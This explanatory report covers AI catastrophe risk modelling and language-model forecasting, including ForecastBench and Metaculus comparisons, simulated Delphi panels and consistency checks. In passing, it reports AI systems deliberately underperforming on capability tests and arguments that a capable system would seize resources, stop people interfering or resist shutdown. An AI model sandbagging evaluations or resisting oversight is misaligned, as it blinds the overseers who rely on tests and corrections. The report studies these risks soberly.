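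Researchers behind both methods worked together on *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts. One of its main concerns is that the number of possible dependencies between parameters grows much faster than the number of parameters. A model with *n* parameters has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so five parameters have 10 pairs and ten have 45. Most current models assume that parameters are independent, which is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it.

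Modellers can't solve this just by adding the missing correlations, because somebody has to guess each one, and the added uncertainty may outweigh the benefit. The workshop paper gives this as a reason to keep models small. But with a small model, more of the reasoning happens unseen in the head of whoever supplies the numbers, as it did with the Analytica sliders.

Some dependencies affect every scenario at once. Murray and colleagues note that all their estimates assume that tests reveal what AI systems can do. If the testers don't try hard enough, or a system deliberately underperforms, all nine totals will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect the probability of such a testing failure would matter more than any other number in the models.

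Attackers and defenders also respond to each other, but the arrows in a standard Bayesian network can't form a loop. Modellers can represent this feedback by giving each month or year its own set of nodes, but then they have to estimate many more probabilities.

### Checking a model without a catastrophe

Nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe against historical records, as engineers can with a model of flood risk, and waiting for the evidence would defeat the model's purpose. The experts at the workshop did not agree on what should count as adequate validation.

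Modellers can vary each input to see how much the model's estimate changes. If a wide range of values for one input leaves the estimate almost unchanged, an error in that input matters little. This test shows which inputs the estimate is sensitive to, but a model whose estimate barely changes can still be wrong.

Researchers can also test parts of a model. Murray and colleagues want to publish predictions of how much AI will help people in controlled trials before the trials take place. This could expose mistakes, as happened when AI helped novices in a laboratory trial much less than forecasters expected. One of their ransomware models predicts that, once AI can solve every BountyBench task, each criminal group will launch so many more attacks that security companies should notice. This prediction can be tested, but it will be hard to tell how much of any increase is due to AI because AI,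 attackers and defenders are all changing at the same time.

The workshop paper also recommends building several models with different assumptions. Two models might disagree about the yearly damage but agree on which of three safeguards would help most, and that may be enough to choose a safeguard. Weather forecasters combine models and give more weight to those that have predicted well, but AI modellers have no such record to set the weights. Agreement between their models may also be misleading if the models use the same tests and experts.

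### Could a simple model show the danger at all?

*Extinction Risks from AI: Invisible to Science?*, a 2024 paper by Vojtech Kovarik, Christian van Merwijk and Ida Mattsson, considers the hypothesis that almost any goal, if an AI system pursued it to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. The paper examines what a formal model would need to contain to help evaluate the arguments for this hypothesis, without taking a position on whether it is true. Each requirement makes the model more complex, so a model simple enough to analyse may leave out what the arguments depend on. Current scientific methods could then fail to detect the danger even if it is real.

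For example, suppose a programmer simulates a robot that makes paperclips in a factory with a fixed supply of wire. Nobody dies in the simulation, however good the robot becomes. According to the arguments for danger, a capable system would look for more resources and stop people from interfering. This robot can't leave the factory or affect anyone, so the simulation is no evidence of safety.

This reasoning could make the hypothesis impossible to refute, because a worried person could dismiss every reassuring model as too simple. But it applies equally to alarming models. If the programmer adds people and a way for the robot to kill them, and it kills them, the result may only reflect what she put in. Before running a model, its builder should therefore check that it can end in either catastrophe or survival, and that the disputed premises are inputs she can change.

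The ransomware model fails this test for extinction because it measures only financial losses. Carlsmith's argument in Analytica passes in a limited sense, because both outcomes are possible and users can change every premise. But users supply the probability that AI systems will seek power, so the model can show them what their beliefs imply without providing evidence that those beliefs are right.

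Scientists can study a complex subject without modeling all of it. Weather models leave out most of the detail of the atmosphere, and people trust them because forecasters check them against the actual weather every day. Researchers can't check a model of extinction that way, but they can test some of its premises on real AI systems, for instance by observing whether a system resists being shut down. These experiments don't require a model of the whole world, though researchers still have to judge how far the results apply to much more powerful systems.

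## AI systems as forecasters

The models in the last section need far more probabilities than a panel of experts has time to supply, so Murray and colleagues had a language model simulate the experts for eight of their nine scenarios. Language models might also help find propositions and keep a large set of probabilities consistent. How useful they are depends first on how well they forecast events whose outcomes people can check.

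### Level with the best humans

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that in October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 on the institute's ForecastBench test, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. The institute later projected in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the best model would match superforecasters in November 2026.

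AI systems caught up with superforecasters sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The highest-ranked was from Cassi, a British startup, and others were from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms, which often call for judgment about one-off events. AI systems had already matched superforecasters in May on questions about data series, such as share prices.

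Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024, so the institute has to estimate how the same people would do on today's questions. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although research shows that teams do better. The institute acknowledges that its estimate gets less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

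The tournaments run by Metaculus avoid both problems. Ten professional forecasters get three days for each question and can see and discuss one another's forecasts, while the bots get an hour and a half. Metaculus compares the two teams with a head-to-head score. On a yes-or-no question, the score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that happened. If the professionals gave it 60% and the bots 54%, the bots score −10.5. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the average for each season in which the ten best bots faced the professionals. The last column translates it into a probability.

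| Season | Bots' score | Bots' probability if the professionals gave 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

Chance alone would usually produce a larger gap than the summer one. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. In September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AI systems came second and fifth.

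The best AI systems now forecast short-range questions about as well as the best people, at a tiny fraction of the cost. On AI catastrophe, they are at most as credible as superforecasters, because nobody has shown that either group's skill extends to forecasts as far out as 2100.

### Prices to copy

Some of the systems' success may come from reading other people's forecasts. On some ForecastBench questions the systems see the current price on a prediction market, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus, examined 527 entrants and found that none had clearly beaten the market price, after allowing for the luck expected among so many. The superforecasters hadn't either, although they and Cassi's system came close.

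Much of the AI systems' accuracy may come from copying market prices, which is a sensible way to forecast an election. A forecaster of AI catastrophe has to do without this help, because no market offers a trustworthy price for human extinction when people who bet on it could not collect if they were right. The Metaculus results are more reassuring on this point because the organisers hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots, though the bots could still search the news.

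Forecasting AI progress is another weakness. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, based partly on conversations with the institute's staff, notes that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem that year at 5%, shortly before OpenAI announced its solution. Some staff think the recent misses on AI amount to one large mistake, because all AI abilities rise together, and they expect forecasts to improve. Others suspect that the usual method, which starts from how often something happened in the past and adjusts slightly, works badly for forecasting AI.

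The models' prompts may add to the problem. Metaculus runs 65 of its own bots on a standard prompt, which includes the advice that good forecasters lean towards the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". Sempere blames this rule for human forecasters' mistakes about AI.

### Simulated panels of experts

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested whether language models can replace an expert panel for estimating quantities that nobody can observe, such as the chance that a criminal with a certain AI system manages to write working malware. The Delphi method, which the University of Queensland used for its 24 kinds of AI risk, normally takes months, but the automated version takes minutes. One model plays five experts, such as a malware analyst, a former intelligence officer and a compliance officer, who all get the same evidence. After the first estimates,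 the model also plays a mediator, who summarises the estimates and the arguments for higher and lower figures without attributing them to anyone. The experts then revise their estimates, and the panel's answer is the average of the revised figures.

Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panel on quantities with known values. They hid an AI system's score on a hacking test and had the panel estimate it from other systems' scores. Across three tests and two models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimated and true scores ranged from 0.87 to 0.95. When they removed the names and descriptions of the systems and the test, the correlation for one test, Cybench, fell to about zero. The models were therefore using this information, as a competent expert would.

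But this was a fairly easy task. One simulated expert reasoned that a system had probably scored about 30%, because it was weaker than two systems that had scored 55% and 38% and stronger than one that had scored 22.5%. Forecasters can't estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe this way, because they have no similar cases with known results to compare it with.

The comparison with people came from an earlier study in which two panels of cybersecurity experts had estimated the chance of successful malware development. The experts based their estimates on five hacking tasks, in the same way as the experts in the ransomware study. The average gap between two panels' estimates was:

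| Panels compared | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Human panel A and human panel B | 16.6 points |
| GPT-5.1 and human panel A | 5.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and human panel A | 12.8 points |

The paper's main result is that GPT-5.1 was closer to panel A than panel B was. GPT-5.1 was 5.0 points from panel A, and panel B was 16.6 points from it, so GPT-5.1 was at least 11.6 points from panel B. Nobody knows which human panel was closer to the truth, so agreeing with one of them is only modest evidence of accuracy. Claude's estimates were generally higher than panel A's, and panel A's were higher than panel B's. Gaps of this size would multiply over an argument with several steps.

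The models and the people disagreed most about one task, for which the models estimated 51% to 61% and the people 30% to 39%. The human experts had noticed that the first team to solve this task took longer than its difficulty warranted, which made the task look harder than it was. The models may have treated the solving time as an accurate measure of difficulty.

### Does the prompt matter?

Lorenz and Fritz also replaced their five characters with five identical superforecasters. The estimates moved by an average of 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Claude. These small changes are reassuring about the effect of a careless prompt, but they also suggest that the five characters did not provide five independent opinions.

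Other attempts to get models to take a different point of view have failed. The institute's staff told Astral Codex Ten that a model asked to assume very fast AI progress raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what the assumption implies.

Metaculus has found that the wording of a prompt matters less with stronger models. Giving a model more computation helps more than changing the prompt. Metaculus ran eight models in both a standard version and one that reasoned at greater length, and the version that reasoned longer scored higher in all eight comparisons. GPT-5.1's average score rose from 4.6 to 11.3, on a scale where 0 is the average bot's score. Because the eight pairs answered the same questions, the comparisons are not fully independent.

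An AI forecaster's accuracy also depends on the software around the model. After surveying 39 developers about the autumn 2025 tournament, Metaculus concluded that choices such as how a bot searches for information and combines forecasts matter more now that everyone uses top models. None of these tests used questions like those about AI catastrophe, so a developer can't tell which choices would improve a forecast for 2100.

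### Finding the parts of a question

Cassi's system writes sub-questions and researches them before forecasting. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues at the company FutureSearch tested that step separately in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026). They had AI systems write 1,499 questions about events in late 2025 and check the answers afterwards. Always forecasting 29%, the share of questions that resolved yes, would have given a Brier score of about 0.207. GPT-5 scored 0.149 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.134.

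On a subset of the questions, splitting each one into sub-questions improved the score from 0.141 to 0.132, which is more than half of the difference between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. This is weaker evidence for splitting an argument the way Carlsmith did, partly because the sub-questions also led to extra research, which may have helped more than the structure. All the questions also resolved within about ten weeks, and many were about regulators, markets and court cases, for which a search turns up relevant facts. There is much less to look up about whether people could regain control of a power-seeking AI system.

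The study is also relevant to using models to list the routes to catastrophe. Bosse and colleagues found that models asked for varied topics mostly repeated themselves. The researchers got variety by giving the models 2,500 different texts to start from, mainly news articles and company forecasts, which led to 14,073 draft questions before filtering. Models without web access also wrote plausible-sounding questions that made no sense, such as whether a space mission would launch by the end of 2025 when it had already been postponed to 2026.

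A researcher could copy this method by prompting models with accident reports, histories of failed regulation and records of AI incidents, instead of asking directly for ways AI might kill everyone. Models can already extract unstated premises from long interviews, so they should be able to do this at scale. The resulting list would still contain only ideas that some text suggested. Researchers could estimate how much such lists miss by repeating the fault-tree experiment with models, using a machine whose full list of faults is not in their training data.

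### Betting against an inconsistent forecaster

When a model supplies hundreds of probabilities, someone has to check that they are consistent with each other. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) presents ten checks, each based on a rule of probability, such as the law of total probability or the chain rule that Carlsmith's multiplication uses.

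They measure how badly a set of answers fails by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against it. The forecaster's probabilities serve as prices, and the trader can move the price of any question from *q* to *p*. This earns the trader ln(*p*/*q*) if the answer is yes, or ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)) if it is no. The trader chooses the prices that maximize its worst-case profit.

Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that a war will start this year and a 60% chance that it won't. The trader's best move is to change these to 44.95% and 55.05%.

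- If war starts: ln(0.4495/0.50) + ln(0.4495/0.40) = −0.1065 + 0.1166 = 0.010
- If it doesn't: ln(0.5505/0.50) + ln(0.5505/0.60) = 0.0962 − 0.0861 = 0.010

The trader makes about one cent whatever happens, on a market with a subsidy of one dollar. Paleka and colleagues count any violation at least this large as a failure. The odds for the trader's 44.95% are the geometric mean of the odds for 50% and 40%, the two chances of war that the model implied.

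The measure penalizes errors in small probabilities heavily, which suits questions about catastrophe. If a model gives 0.1% to an AI catastrophe and 98% to no catastrophe, its answers fall 1.9 points short of 100%, but the guaranteed profit is 0.012, worse than in the war example. The same gap near 50% would give a profit of only about 0.0004. The model's two answers imply risks of 0.1% and 2%, which differ by a factor of 20.

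Paleka and colleagues then compared the violations with accuracy, using about a dozen combinations of model and prompt from 2024. The table gives the correlation across these forecasters between average violation and Brier score. A high correlation means that the less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Questions from forecasting platforms | Questions written from news articles |
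|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability, two events | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chain rule, three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Law of total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The first two rows are encouraging, because a forecaster of AI catastrophe needs to handle chains of conditional probabilities and can run these checks without waiting until 2100. But models that do better on one kind of task tend to do better on others too. Models' error rates on a general exam correlated with their Brier scores on the same two sets of questions at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the figures for all ten checks. Some of the high figures may also be due to chance, since there were ten checks and so few forecasters.

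Forcing a model to be consistent did not make it reliably more accurate. Paleka and colleagues replaced a model's answers with the trader's prices. The new answers more often passed the checks they had been adjusted for, but did no better on other checks or on real outcomes. This is compatible with the theorem that the nearest coherent forecast always scores better, because the theorem concerns the total score over all the related questions. The trader's profit equals the improvement in that total, which is often tiny. The score on a single question can still get worse. In the example, this would happen if war started, because the chance of war fell from 50% to 45%.

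Some checks are also easy to pass, since answering 50% to every question satisfies those on opposites, rephrased questions and total probability.

### Conditional questions

The chain-rule check would matter less if models understood conditional questions poorly. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested this around late 2025, models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. In November 2026, its experts told Astral Codex Ten that they expected gradual improvement but still thought models were worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and that they were preparing a new test. Cassi replied that it is confident in its conditional forecasts and already sells them (Astral Codex Ten, *Open Thread 461*). Sales don't show that the forecasts are accurate, so the question remains open until the institute publishes the new test's results.

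If models become good at conditional questions, the number of probabilities will no longer be an obstacle, because a model could supply a full joint distribution over 20 propositions for only the cost of computing. A forecaster could also hold ten background variables fixed and begin to separate a policy's effects from things merely correlated with it, which was not possible with the answers from the 2023 debates.

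The institute is testing this kind of causal forecasting on Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see what the decision caused. They can't do this with real events, so the game can only suggest how much accuracy models lose when they move from ordinary to causal questions.

The person running the model also has to choose between consistency and independence. Lorenz and Fritz note that if a model answers each question without seeing its earlier answers, they can't influence it, but its answers may contradict each other. If the model can see its earlier answers, its forecasts will be more consistent, but an early mistake can affect all the later ones.

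### A thousand copies of one opinion

People already ask AI systems about AI catastrophe. In *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, Hanania describes a livestream in which he and a Metaculus director asked the company's Autocast tool whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100. There are particular reasons to be careful with the answers.

Language models learn from the same published text, which includes the essays, surveys and estimates that earlier sections describe. A model that gives 5% may have worked it out, or may have absorbed how often people write "5%". Asking more models helps little if they all learned from the same sources. If *n* estimates have errors of the same typical size, and any two errors have correlation *r*, the average of them is as accurate as

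*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent estimates. With a made-up correlation of 0.8, a thousand models are worth 1.25 independent ones. Ten human experts with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.7. In Wilson's summer results, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far below the −0.26 of the best ten. That drop is partly due to adding weaker bots, but it shows that numbers alone don't make a panel good.

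AI companies also have an interest in their models' forecasts. A company that wants to avoid regulation might prefer its model to give reassuring figures, while one that advertises its concern for safety might prefer worrying ones. Training a model to sound balanced about its own dangers could also pull its estimate towards a moderate number, even if the company didn't intend that. A comparison of one model from each of two companies, on one topic, can't show whether Claude's higher estimates of malware risk reflect Anthropic's outlook.

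Researchers could test whether a model's forecasts are biased toward its maker's interests by comparing models from companies and countries with opposite interests, or the same model before and after its maker trained it to converse. They could also score its forecasts on questions where the maker has a stake and the answer will soon be known, such as whether a regulator will fine the company. If those forecasts tend to err in the company's favor, the model's forecasts about extinction deserve less trust.

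Human forecasters have similar faults. They often read the same material, and many AI experts work for AI companies or for organisations that campaign about the danger. People also get tired and remember their previous answers, while a researcher can ask a model the same question thousands of times, changing one thing each time. She could ask for the risk as a percentage and as "1 in X", to see whether a model's estimate falls as much as the public's did. She could also add or remove a single argument and measure how much the estimate changes.

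However, removing an argument from the prompt doesn't remove it from what the model learned in training. Two of the three hacking tests in the Delphi study were newer than the models' training data, so the models couldn't have memorised the results. But most arguments about AI risk are years old, so models may have learned them in training.

Astral Codex Ten describes an ideal test of long-range forecasting, in which a model stripped of all knowledge of modern events makes forecasts. For instance, a model trained only on text written up to 1975 could answer hundreds of questions about the year 2000, and researchers could score its answers the same day. Its developers would have to exclude every later document, leaving it less text to learn from than today's models have. If this worked, it would provide a 25-year track record that no living forecaster could match, on every kind of question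 except those about human extinction.
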